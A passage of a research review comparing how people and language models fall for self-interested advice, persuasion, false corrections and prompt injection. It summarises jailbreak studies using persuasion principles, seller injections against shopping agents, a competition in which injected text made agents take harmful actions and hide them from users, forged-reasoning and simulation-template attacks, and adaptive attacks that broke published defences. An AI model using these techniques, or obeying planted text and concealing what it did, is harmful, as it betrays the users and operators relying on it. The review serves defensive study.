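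If the words alone reveal so little, neither people nor models can show much skill, and comparing them mostly measures how suspicious each is. Detecting real lies usually depends on information outside the message. Markowitz and Levine name evidence and confessions as the best ways to catch a liar, and their test excluded both. An adviser's motive is also outside information, and it is often available before the lie is exposed.

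### Advice from someone who stands to gain

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models take a speaker's motives into account. In the first, two players each estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. The second player then either received a number from the first as advice or secretly saw the first player's real answer. In some versions the players were competing, so the adviser had a reason to mislead.

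GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their answers less towards another player's advice than towards that player's secretly observed answer, as people had done in an earlier study. They were also more sensitive than people to whether the players were competing. But when they reasoned step by step, they moved further overall than people had. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, while people had moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for the observed answer. A model can therefore be right to give less weight to a source with a stake in the outcome than to a neutral one, and still be easier to sway than a person.

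The second experiment used a mathematical model of how a rational listener should treat a recommendation. It assumes that the speaker cares about a mixture of the listener's reward, *R*<sub>L</sub>, and their own, *R*<sub>S</sub>:

*R* = λ*R*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ)*R*<sub>S</sub>

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker is more likely to make a recommendation the higher its combined reward. The listener infers from the recommendation how good the product is likely to be.

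Suppose a good fund would gain an investor 2 units, a bad one would lose them 2, and the adviser earns a commission of 3 on either. The adviser gives the investor's outcome a weight of λ and the commission a weight of 1 − λ. For a close friend with λ = 0.9, the combined reward is 2.1 for recommending a good fund and −1.5 for a bad one. The friend will usually recommend only good funds, so the recommendation is informative. For a salesman with λ = 0.2, the rewards are 2.8 and 2.0, so he will tend to recommend both, and the investor should learn very little from what he says.

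Wu and colleagues tested this with recommendations in finance, property and medicine. Four characters, some closer to the listener than others, each appeared with four incentives. The models rated the recommended option, how trustworthy each character was and how much each incentive was worth. The researchers used each model's own ratings of trust and incentives to calculate how a rational listener would rate the option. They compared this with the model's actual rating using a correlation, *r*, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

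| Model | Agreement with the rational listener | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The first three results are strong evidence that a model can discount a self-interested source when the incentive is explicit. DeepSeek-R1 did reasonably well when it was the listener (0.79), but showed no useful sensitivity to motives when it was advising a user (−0.14). Three small open models also did poorly, with agreement ranging from 0.29 to 0.61. The test made vigilance fairly easy, though, because each model rated all 16 combinations of character and incentive in one conversation, where little else changed between questions.

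The models' agreement with the rational listener fell sharply in the third experiment, which used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, agreement ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the other details in a real advert, which they say distract the models from the speaker's motives. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations, significantly in eight, but the highest was still only 0.31. Agreement was also better for short transcripts than for long ones, but this result is shaky because six of the 24 correlations behind it are zero to at least 14 decimal places. Real ratings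 would hardly ever produce that, so the ratings in those groups may not have varied at all.

The adverts also differed less from one another than the characters in the second experiment did. Every channel had taken money to promote a product, whereas the characters varied widely in closeness and incentive. When trust and incentives vary little, other influences on the ratings matter more and the correlation falls, even if the listener is properly sceptical of all the adverts. An *r* below 0.2 shows that the models' judgments were inconsistent with their own views of the speaker, but it doesn't show that people would have done better, because no people rated the adverts.

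### Agents with a dishonest adviser

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested actions instead of ratings, and used much newer models. Six agents, running on models that included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, had to navigate dangerous websites, avoid shopping scams and decide which changes to accept into a software project. With no adviser, they solved 71% of the tasks on average. A helpful adviser raised that to 91%, and a malicious one cut it to 31%.

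The agents could recognise the bad advice as bad when the researchers asked them to rate the outcomes it would lead to. On a scale from −1 to 1, they gave an average of −0.47 to the outcomes the malicious adviser was steering them towards and 0.54 to those the helpful adviser recommended. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trust advisers naively rather than lacking the ability to judge them. The evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, because the models rated the outcomes of actions, not the adviser's intentions. The study also had only four web-navigation tasks and ten of each other kind, so the results for individual models are rough.

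When the instructions warned that the recommendation might be manipulative and told the agent to follow it only if it was correct, success with the malicious adviser rose by 18 points on average, which recovered part of the loss. The gain was 25 to 28 points on websites and shopping, but less than one point on software changes. The same warning lowered success by about 16 points when the adviser was helpful.

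Robinson and colleagues got better protection from a scaffold that keeps the advice away from the model's own reasoning. The scaffold makes three separate queries: one to identify the action the adviser wants, one to rate where that action would lead, with the adviser's argument withheld, and one to choose an action as if there were no adviser. It also keeps a running estimate of how useful the adviser is, and follows the advice only if that estimate exceeds an estimate of the agent's own ability.

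With this scaffold, the agents solved 67% of the tasks with a malicious adviser and 74% with a helpful one. Both figures are close to the 71% they solved with no adviser. The scaffold seems to have protected them largely by making them ignore advice, which also gives up most of the benefit of a good adviser.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested models with false statistics instead of a hidden motive and found a similar split between what models can detect and what they act on. Six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source backed its estimate with a margin of error only 0.06 percentage points wide, which is impossible for a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. Within the discussion, though, impossible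 statistics added about three-quarters as much influence as valid ones.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the margin looked unrealistically precise but still estimated 52–55%, close to the suspect source's 49% and far from the 82% that the other sources supported. The web agents that noticed a ticked box and left it ticked behaved similarly. The models rarely found a subtler flaw in marketing statistics even when they reviewed the claim alone, so in that case they lacked the ability to spot it.

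Telling the models to think critically made no meaningful difference, and more specific instructions often reduced their trust in valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but that description is too strong for some of their results. When told to check that the numbers were consistent, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the impossible statistics 0.24 less weight and the valid ones only 0.05 less, on a scale where 1 means fully adopting the source's estimate.

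On this evidence, the more capable models can mostly discount a self-interested source, but they often don't unless reminded. A reminder only partly fixes this, and it can make the model reject good advice along with bad. People may have the same problem, since according to truth-default theory they too believe what they are told until something makes them suspicious. Neither Robinson and colleagues nor Pradhan and Goley gave their tasks to people, so we don't know how many people would have followed the malicious adviser.

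## Giving way to persuasion and social pressure

The malicious adviser in Robinson and colleagues' experiment argued for its bad advice, so the agents had arguments to examine. Much everyday persuasion gives people little or no reason to agree, but they often do anyway, as when someone flatters them, a caller claims to be an expert or a customer keeps repeating a demand. Language models also give in to this kind of pressure, but hardly any studies have tested people and models under the same conditions.

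### Seven principles of persuasion

In *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini describes seven principles that make people more likely to say yes. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), including Cialdini, tested all seven on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. For each request and principle, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt that didn't, then ran each prompt 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations.

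GPT-4o-mini complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. The increase was similar for both requests tested. *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% when the request was for an insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% when it involved a drug.

The May 2026 version of *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* tested newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues asked for instructions to make six regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

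| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | GPT-4o-mini, insult | Newer models, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | a famous expert | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | an easier request first | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | praise for the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | a favour that took effort | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | a short time limit | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
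| Social proof | a claim that others do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | a family bond | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Schneier and Raghavan had named flattery, false urgency and appeals to groupthink as tricks that work on models. In the newer models, flattery added only seven points and false urgency only nine, while social proof added 19. The models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them.

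Meincke and colleagues suggest that the effect shrank because the newer models reason and the request was harder than asking for an insult. The harder request is a weak explanation, because persuasion had added 38 percentage points to GPT-4o-mini's compliance on the drug request alone. But the substances and prompts also changed between the studies, so it's unclear whether reasoning made the effect smaller.

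The control prompts show that compliance also depends heavily on wording other than the persuasion technique. GPT-4o-mini insulted the user in 19% of conversations when the request came with no preamble, but in 90% when the user first mentioned a study in which only 8% of models had complied. This second prompt was meant to be unpersuasive but worked better than five of the seven persuasive prompts, apparently because mentioning a study mattered more than what the study had found.

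Commitment had the largest effect in the newer models, but its control was the least well matched. The control was a single direct request, whereas in the persuasive version the model had already answered a similar request. The model may have been keeping to a commitment, as people do, or just continuing the pattern of the conversation. The average effect falls to about 12 points when only the other six principles are counted.

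Similar experiments on people have produced effects about as large. In the best-known test of commitment, published by the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser in 1966, 22% of householders agreed to let a team of strangers spend two hours listing the products in their home. Among those who had first answered a short telephone survey, 53% agreed. The effect of social proof can be much smaller. In a 2008 hotel experiment by Noah Goldstein, Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius, 35% of guests reused their towels after reading a standard environmental message, compared with 44% after reading that most guests did so.

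The 31-point rise among householders and the 36-point rise in the newer models can't be subtracted to give a gap, because they don't come from a matched comparison. The householders were asked for a harmless favour that would take up their time, whereas the models were asked for something their developers had trained them to refuse, and they gave up nothing by complying. Meincke and colleagues also chose substances for which the models complied only some of the time, which leaves the most room for a prompt to make a difference. And each householder answered once, while 500 conversations with one model measure how much that model's answers vary. Researchers could make a matched comparison by asking customer-service staff and models to break the same company rule, using the same persuasive messages.

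### Sellers who manipulate shopping agents

Persuasion can also change whom a model pays. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The shopping agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for an order. They were told to meet all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

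The paper lists six strategies for a seller's description of its business. One is an honest description, which serves as the control. Three are familiar from human advertising: fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. The last two are prompt injections, one a plain instruction to choose this seller and the other an instruction presented as an emergency.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all five manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, and manipulative sellers usually averaged less than one payment out of a possible three. The exception was the emergency injection, which raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. Under prompt injection, shopping agents running on GPT-4o or either of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulative seller. The two open models also sent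 extra payments in response to fake awards and invented reviews.

Qwen3-14B made few payments to manipulative sellers, but it made few payments of any kind. Some of its apparent resistance came from failing to do the task, as with the weaker web agents on deceptive pages.

All the models, including those that resisted manipulation, favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took it every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A dishonest seller dealing with Sonnet 4.5 might therefore gain more by replying quickly than by inventing an award.

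No people shopped in this market, so the experiment can't show whether the weaker models were more gullible than human customers. Invented reviews and fake awards exist because they work on some people. The prompt injections are harder to compare, since a diner who read one would probably think it was an error on the page.

### Which arguments change minds

Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared people and models on the same arguments in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* They collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, both replies answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, played the original poster, read each reply separately, and judged whether it had changed "their"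 view.

The models were poor at predicting which replies had worked. Their agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since half the replies had succeeded, the models matched the poster's verdict 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

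The models varied widely in how readily they changed their minds overall. Judging by the published error rates, GLM-4.7 found about a third of the replies persuasive and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. These figures can't be meaningfully compared with a human rate, because the researchers picked one successful and one unsuccessful reply from each discussion, which fixed the human rate at 50%.

The comparison is more useful for identifying which features of an argument matter. People and models both found longer replies and replies with links more persuasive. People were more persuaded by replies that brought in material absent from the original post, while models were more persuaded by replies that stayed close to the poster's own words. Confident wording helped with people but made no detectable difference to models. The paper also concludes that models respond more to formatting such as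 bullet points, but this is doubtful because formatting had almost the same estimated effect on both, and the human result only just missed statistical significance.

Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of people and, on average, 24% of models. Only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were of this kind, so the human figure is rough. Replies that combined logic, emotion and an appeal to the writer's credibility were more common, and they persuaded 57% of people and 66% of models. Chen and colleagues conclude that, compared with people, models give too much weight to credentials and personal experience. If so, a false claim of expertise may sway a model more effectively than an emotional appeal.

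All eight models became more resistant when they acted as outside observers and predicted whether a reply would change the poster's mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated about 20% of the replies persuasive, down from about 80%. People tend to make the opposite mistake, believing that persuasion affects others more than it affects them.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster treats the argument as a message addressed to it and tends to accommodate the sender. That is plausible, but the questions in the two prompts also differ. An observer who knows that most arguments fail to change anyone's mind has good reason to answer "no", regardless of any pressure to agree.

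### Telling a correction from a bluff

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite traces it to training on human preferences, in which people choose between a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree whether or not the user is right. Meincke and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results, and add that models may have picked up deference to experts and loyalty to family from their training text. These explanations fit the evidence, but neither study tested them by changing how a model was trained.

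Giving way to a user is sometimes correct, because users are sometimes right. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore tested seven models on questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the answer or named a textbook, but never gave an argument, so the model could only go back and check its own work.

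To analyse the results, Basta and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard method for studying yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. It starts from two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is how often the model gives way when the user is right, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is how often it gives way when the user is wrong. From these come two measures:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
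- Bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is higher when the model gives way more often to valid corrections than to false ones. Bias measures the model's overall resistance to correction, and is negative for models that give way easily.

Take GPT-6 Luna, facing a user who claims expertise. It accepted 60.8% of valid corrections and 6.7% of false ones. Here *z*(0.608) is about 0.27 and *z*(0.067) is about −1.50, so its sensitivity is 0.27 + 1.50 = 1.77 and its bias is −½(0.27 − 1.50), or about 0.61. Ministral 3B, a small open model, accepted 87.6% of valid corrections, which looks better until one sees that it also accepted 62.0% of false ones. Its sensitivity is only about 0.85 and its bias about −0.73. (The paper's own figures differ slightly because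 of an adjustment for rates near 0% or 100%.)

Only GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro were good at telling whether the user was right or wrong, with sensitivity between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure. Llama 3.3 70B gave way at least 96% of the time in both cases. When the user simply asked it to double-check, it changed a correct answer only 4% of the time, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why it gave way.

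Naming a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four of them worse at discriminating. DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped a correct answer in 97.3% of conversations when the user cited a book that does not exist. Stronger wording made little difference for most models, but the GPT-6 models gave way less often when the wording was stronger. In nearly every condition, models were most likely to give way at the first challenge.

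Even high sensitivity does not prove that a model recognises a valid correction. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder for it, so it may be less confident in those answers and change them more easily whatever the user says. The study also had no human participants, and people may also defer to a confident specialist who cites a textbook they have not read.

### Why stubbornness is no cure

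A model that never gave way would reject every true correction along with every bluff, so it would be no better at telling the two apart than a model that always gave way.

Basta and colleagues tested a milder version of this remedy. They instructed three of the models to treat claimed expertise or insistence as a reason to check an answer again, and to change it only if the check or a specific argument supported the change. These are the results when the user claimed expertise:

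| Model | Instruction | Accepts false corrections | Accepts valid corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | none | 6.7% | 60.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | check first | 0.7% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | check first | 10.7% | 38.0% |
| Ministral 3B | none | 62.0% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 3B | check first | 78.0% | 86.7% |

The instruction prevented six mistakes by GPT-6 Luna for every 100 false corrections, but made it miss 29 improvements for every 100 valid ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, the instruction helps overall only when fewer than about one correction in six is valid. Llama benefited much more because it had been giving way to almost every correction, and for Llama the instruction helps overall when fewer than about 59% of corrections are valid. The instruction backfired on Ministral 3B.

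How readily a model should accept corrections therefore depends on who is talking to it. An attacker's corrections are all false, while an ordinary user who objects may well have found a real mistake. A developer who writes one instruction for both has to accept some errors with each, unless the model gets better at telling true corrections from false ones. The instruction improved that ability only in Llama, and part of the measured improvement may be due to the difficulty of measuring the ability when Llama gave way nearly every time.

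Giving the model a reliable fact to check may work better. In a second experiment, the same seven models acted as customer-support agents who could change the email address on an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. In 960 conversations each, five of the models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made the change without that confirmation, however the user pressed them. They also carried out at least 98% of requests from verified users, so they weren't just refusing everything.

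The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B sometimes changed the address for an unverified user, mostly after the user claimed to have authority. Ministral 8B rarely did that, but it refused half the verified users and told another fifth that it had made the change when it had not.

This test was easy in one respect, because the system message settled the question and the model had instructions to trust it. All 30 scenarios also came from one template, and the simulated user followed a script that did not adapt to the model's replies.

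## Organised attacks on models and the effect of repeated attempts

Unlike that scripted user, a real attacker can change the wording after every failure. Public competitions now pay people to do this, and some software revises attacks automatically. These competitions and programs give the best evidence of how well models resist someone who keeps trying.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

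The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%).

The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the inbox includes a marketing message that the participant has written. The participant's goal is to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. All the harmful actions were related to the agent's task, so none stood out as an absurd request.

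Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text, the tools it had used so far, and the exact action they had to trigger. They did not see the tools' full definitions. After each attempt they could read the agent's response, revise their text and start again from the same point.

In nearly all the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid what it had done. Users tend to read only an agent's final reply, so if the reply reveals the attack, they have a chance to undo the damage. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the reply revealed it. The concealment requirement greatly lowered the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, for an overall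 success rate of 8.5%, the highest in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%. It concealed the harmful action in only about 24% of the cases where it took it, so it probably took the action in about 2% of attempts.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition and advised on its design. But Gray Swan ran the event and wrote the paper, and participants did not know which model they were attacking, so favouritism is unlikely to explain Claude's low rate.

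All but three of the 13 models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5) ran without step-by-step reasoning, to keep the comparison fair to models that lack it. The results may therefore understate how well some models resist attacks in ordinary use. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran a set of successful attacks, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports a bigger difference on computer-use tasks. An automated attacker with 200 attempts broke 28.6% of the scenarios when reasoning was off and none when it was on. The percentages in that test are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests it had as few as 14 scenarios. But reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable to deceptive shopping pages.

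Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, where the agent reads the planted text once and responds once. They reason that real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation. They also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models. But a skilled attacker could exceed these rates, because they average over experts and beginners, and a small number of participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. The design also excludes attacks that build up over several exchanges.

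Text that imitates the model's own reasoning was the most successful technique, working in 4.3% of the attempts that used it. Telling the agent to suspend its doubts worked 4.1% of the time, and promising rewards or threatening punishment worked 4.0% of the time. Rewards and threats are familiar ways to pressure people, but forged reasoning has no close human equivalent, because an outsider can't write a sentence that a person mistakes for their own thought. The ranking is rough, since some participants used one favourite technique repeatedly. It's also unclear how well forged reasoning works on models that do their own reasoning.

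### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

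Attacks that had beaten a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but rarely the other way round. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen never worked on Opus and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. An attacker therefore gains little by practising on a weak model before attacking a strong one.

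Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the attacks on resistant models exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but selection would produce much the same pattern of transfer. Weak attacks fail against a resistant model, so those that succeed are likely to be strong. Participants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If those scenarios were easier for every model, attacks from them would transfer well whatever weakness they exploited. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next.

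Some attacks needed little adapting. One template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with small changes to the wording. One participant wrote all 63 versions. A swindler can also reuse a good story on many victims, but this story worked for different jobs as well as different targets.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

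Developers often test their defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks and find that almost no attack succeeds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that such tests are misleading because they use a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated attacker. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

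The defences worked in four ways:

- extra instructions, for example marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request after the untrusted material
- training the model on known attacks
- a separate filter that tries to detect attacks
- a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about, such as running the agent a second time with a different task to see whether it still takes the same actions

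The main automated method was a search in which one language model proposed an attack, the defended system responded, and another model scored how close the attack came to succeeding. The search then revised the more promising attempts, up to a limit of 800 queries. A second method used reinforcement learning to adjust the attacking model itself, so that it produced more attacks like those that had worked.

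Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, in which agents do simulated office and travel tasks. The table below compares the adaptive search with a fixed attack supplied with AgentDojo, for two of the four models they tested. One defence trains the model itself, so it isn't in the table.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
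| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in three-quarters of the test cases. When the search succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed only 13 queries. GPT-5 Mini was harder to beat. The search's success rate against it didn't exceed 81% with any defence, so the claim of 90% or more doesn't hold for every model.

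Training models on known attacks failed in a similar way. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported that 2% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks using reinforcement learning got past Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, in every test.

The filters that gave the most protection also interfered with ordinary work. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its legitimate tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

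They did not test defences that make an agent settle on its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Text that arrives later can't change such a plan, so the attack could not have succeeded in most of their test cases. But many tasks can't be planned in advance, because an agent often has to read an email before it can decide what to do about it. The 12 broken defences all relied in some way on a model to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, so the results provide little evidence about defences that don't.

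### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition, with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, and report that people beat every challenge. Yet five of the published success rates are 0.0%. Both can be true only if fewer than one in 2,000 submissions to those challenges succeeded, which rounds to 0.0%.

In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That compares up to 500 people with a single run of the software. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person and the software were therefore about equally good, and much of the group's advantage came from its size.

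Human success rates per submission were much lower than the search's, and the defences had mixed effects on them. With MELON, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. PromptGuard probably didn't cause the rise, since people put different amounts of effort into each challenge, but there is no sign that it hindered attackers. MELON didn't prevent attacks, but it does seem to have made them more laborious, which has some value.

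### How the risk grows with each attempt

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and beat every model in all 44 scenarios. Gray Swan later measured the effect of repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, using attacks from the competition that had worked on several models.

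According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, these attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* adds that the last figure is for the model with reasoning switched on. With *p* = 0.047, ten attempts should all fail 0.953^10 = 61.8% of the time, leaving a 38.2% chance of success. For a hundred attempts, the formula gives 99.2%. Willison describes a chart from Anthropic with the rates for two rival models, which also fall short of the formula:

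| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, formula | 10 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, formula | 100 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38.2% | 33.6% | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 73.7% | 60.7% | over 99.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 74.0% | 58.2% | over 99.9% | 87.8% |

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that scenarios differ in difficulty. The 4.7% is an average, but the formula applies it to every scenario. Suppose instead that 37% of the scenarios are immune to these attacks and each attempt on the rest has a 7.5% chance of success. The average for one attempt is still 4.7%. After ten attempts, the attacks have succeeded in about 54% of the vulnerable scenarios, which is 34% of the total. After a hundred, they have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, but the total cannot rise above 63%.

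These figures match the ones for Opus almost exactly, but other mixtures would also fit. A scenario where one attempt in a thousand succeeds would look immune in most tests, since a hundred attempts would break it less than 10% of the time. A simple split into immune and vulnerable scenarios fits the other two models less well. It predicts a rate of about 70% for each after ten attempts, but the measured rates were around 60%, so their scenarios probably range more gradually from easy to hard.

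The attacks could also explain part of the shortfall. If many of the hundred used the same template, they would tend to fail together, and the later ones would add little. They also came from a fixed collection, so an attack written for a particular scenario might still succeed where all of them failed. The levelling-off at 63% is therefore a limit of this set of attacks and does not prove that Opus is safe in the other 37% of scenarios.

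An adaptive attacker also succeeds much less often over repeated attempts than the formula predicts. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 without reasoning on coding tasks, the success rate was 0.7% for one attempt and 17.5% within 200, where the formula predicts about 75%. Learning from failures should push the rate above the formula's prediction, so the differences between scenarios must have been large enough to outweigh that effect.

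*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting 50 trials of each of 21 scenarios against the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three in which none succeeded. In the Arena, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or roughly 320 per scenario, yet in most scenarios no attempt succeeded.

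An average rate can therefore mislead a company that uses an agent for one job. Attacks on that job may almost never work, or they may work on the third or fourth try. An attacker who can choose the target will look for the second kind of job, and has good reason to move on after repeated failures. In the example with immune scenarios, after 50 failures in a row there is about a 97% chance that the scenario is immune.

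Working backwards from many attempts to one is just as unreliable. From the 63% rate for Opus at a hundred attempts, the formula gives a rate of about 1% for one attempt, but the actual rate was 4.7%. The single-attempt rate behind Help Net Security's 50% is probably also higher than the formula suggests.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an attacker with 100 attempts per website environment. It reported that 8.0% of the individual attacks the model encountered succeeded without extra safeguards, and 1.4% with its newest ones. These rates don't give the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so they can't be compared with the 63%. Rates for newer models are lower. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives 0.2% for one attempt on Claude Opus 5 and 2.0% within 15, though on a different Gray Swan test.

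### The missing human baseline

In both the Arena and Nasr and colleagues' competition, people took part only as attackers, so neither study measured how often a person doing the agent's job would fall for the same planted messages. Without a human rate to compare with the 0.5% for Opus and the 8.5% for Gemini, the gap between people and models on prompt injection is unknown.

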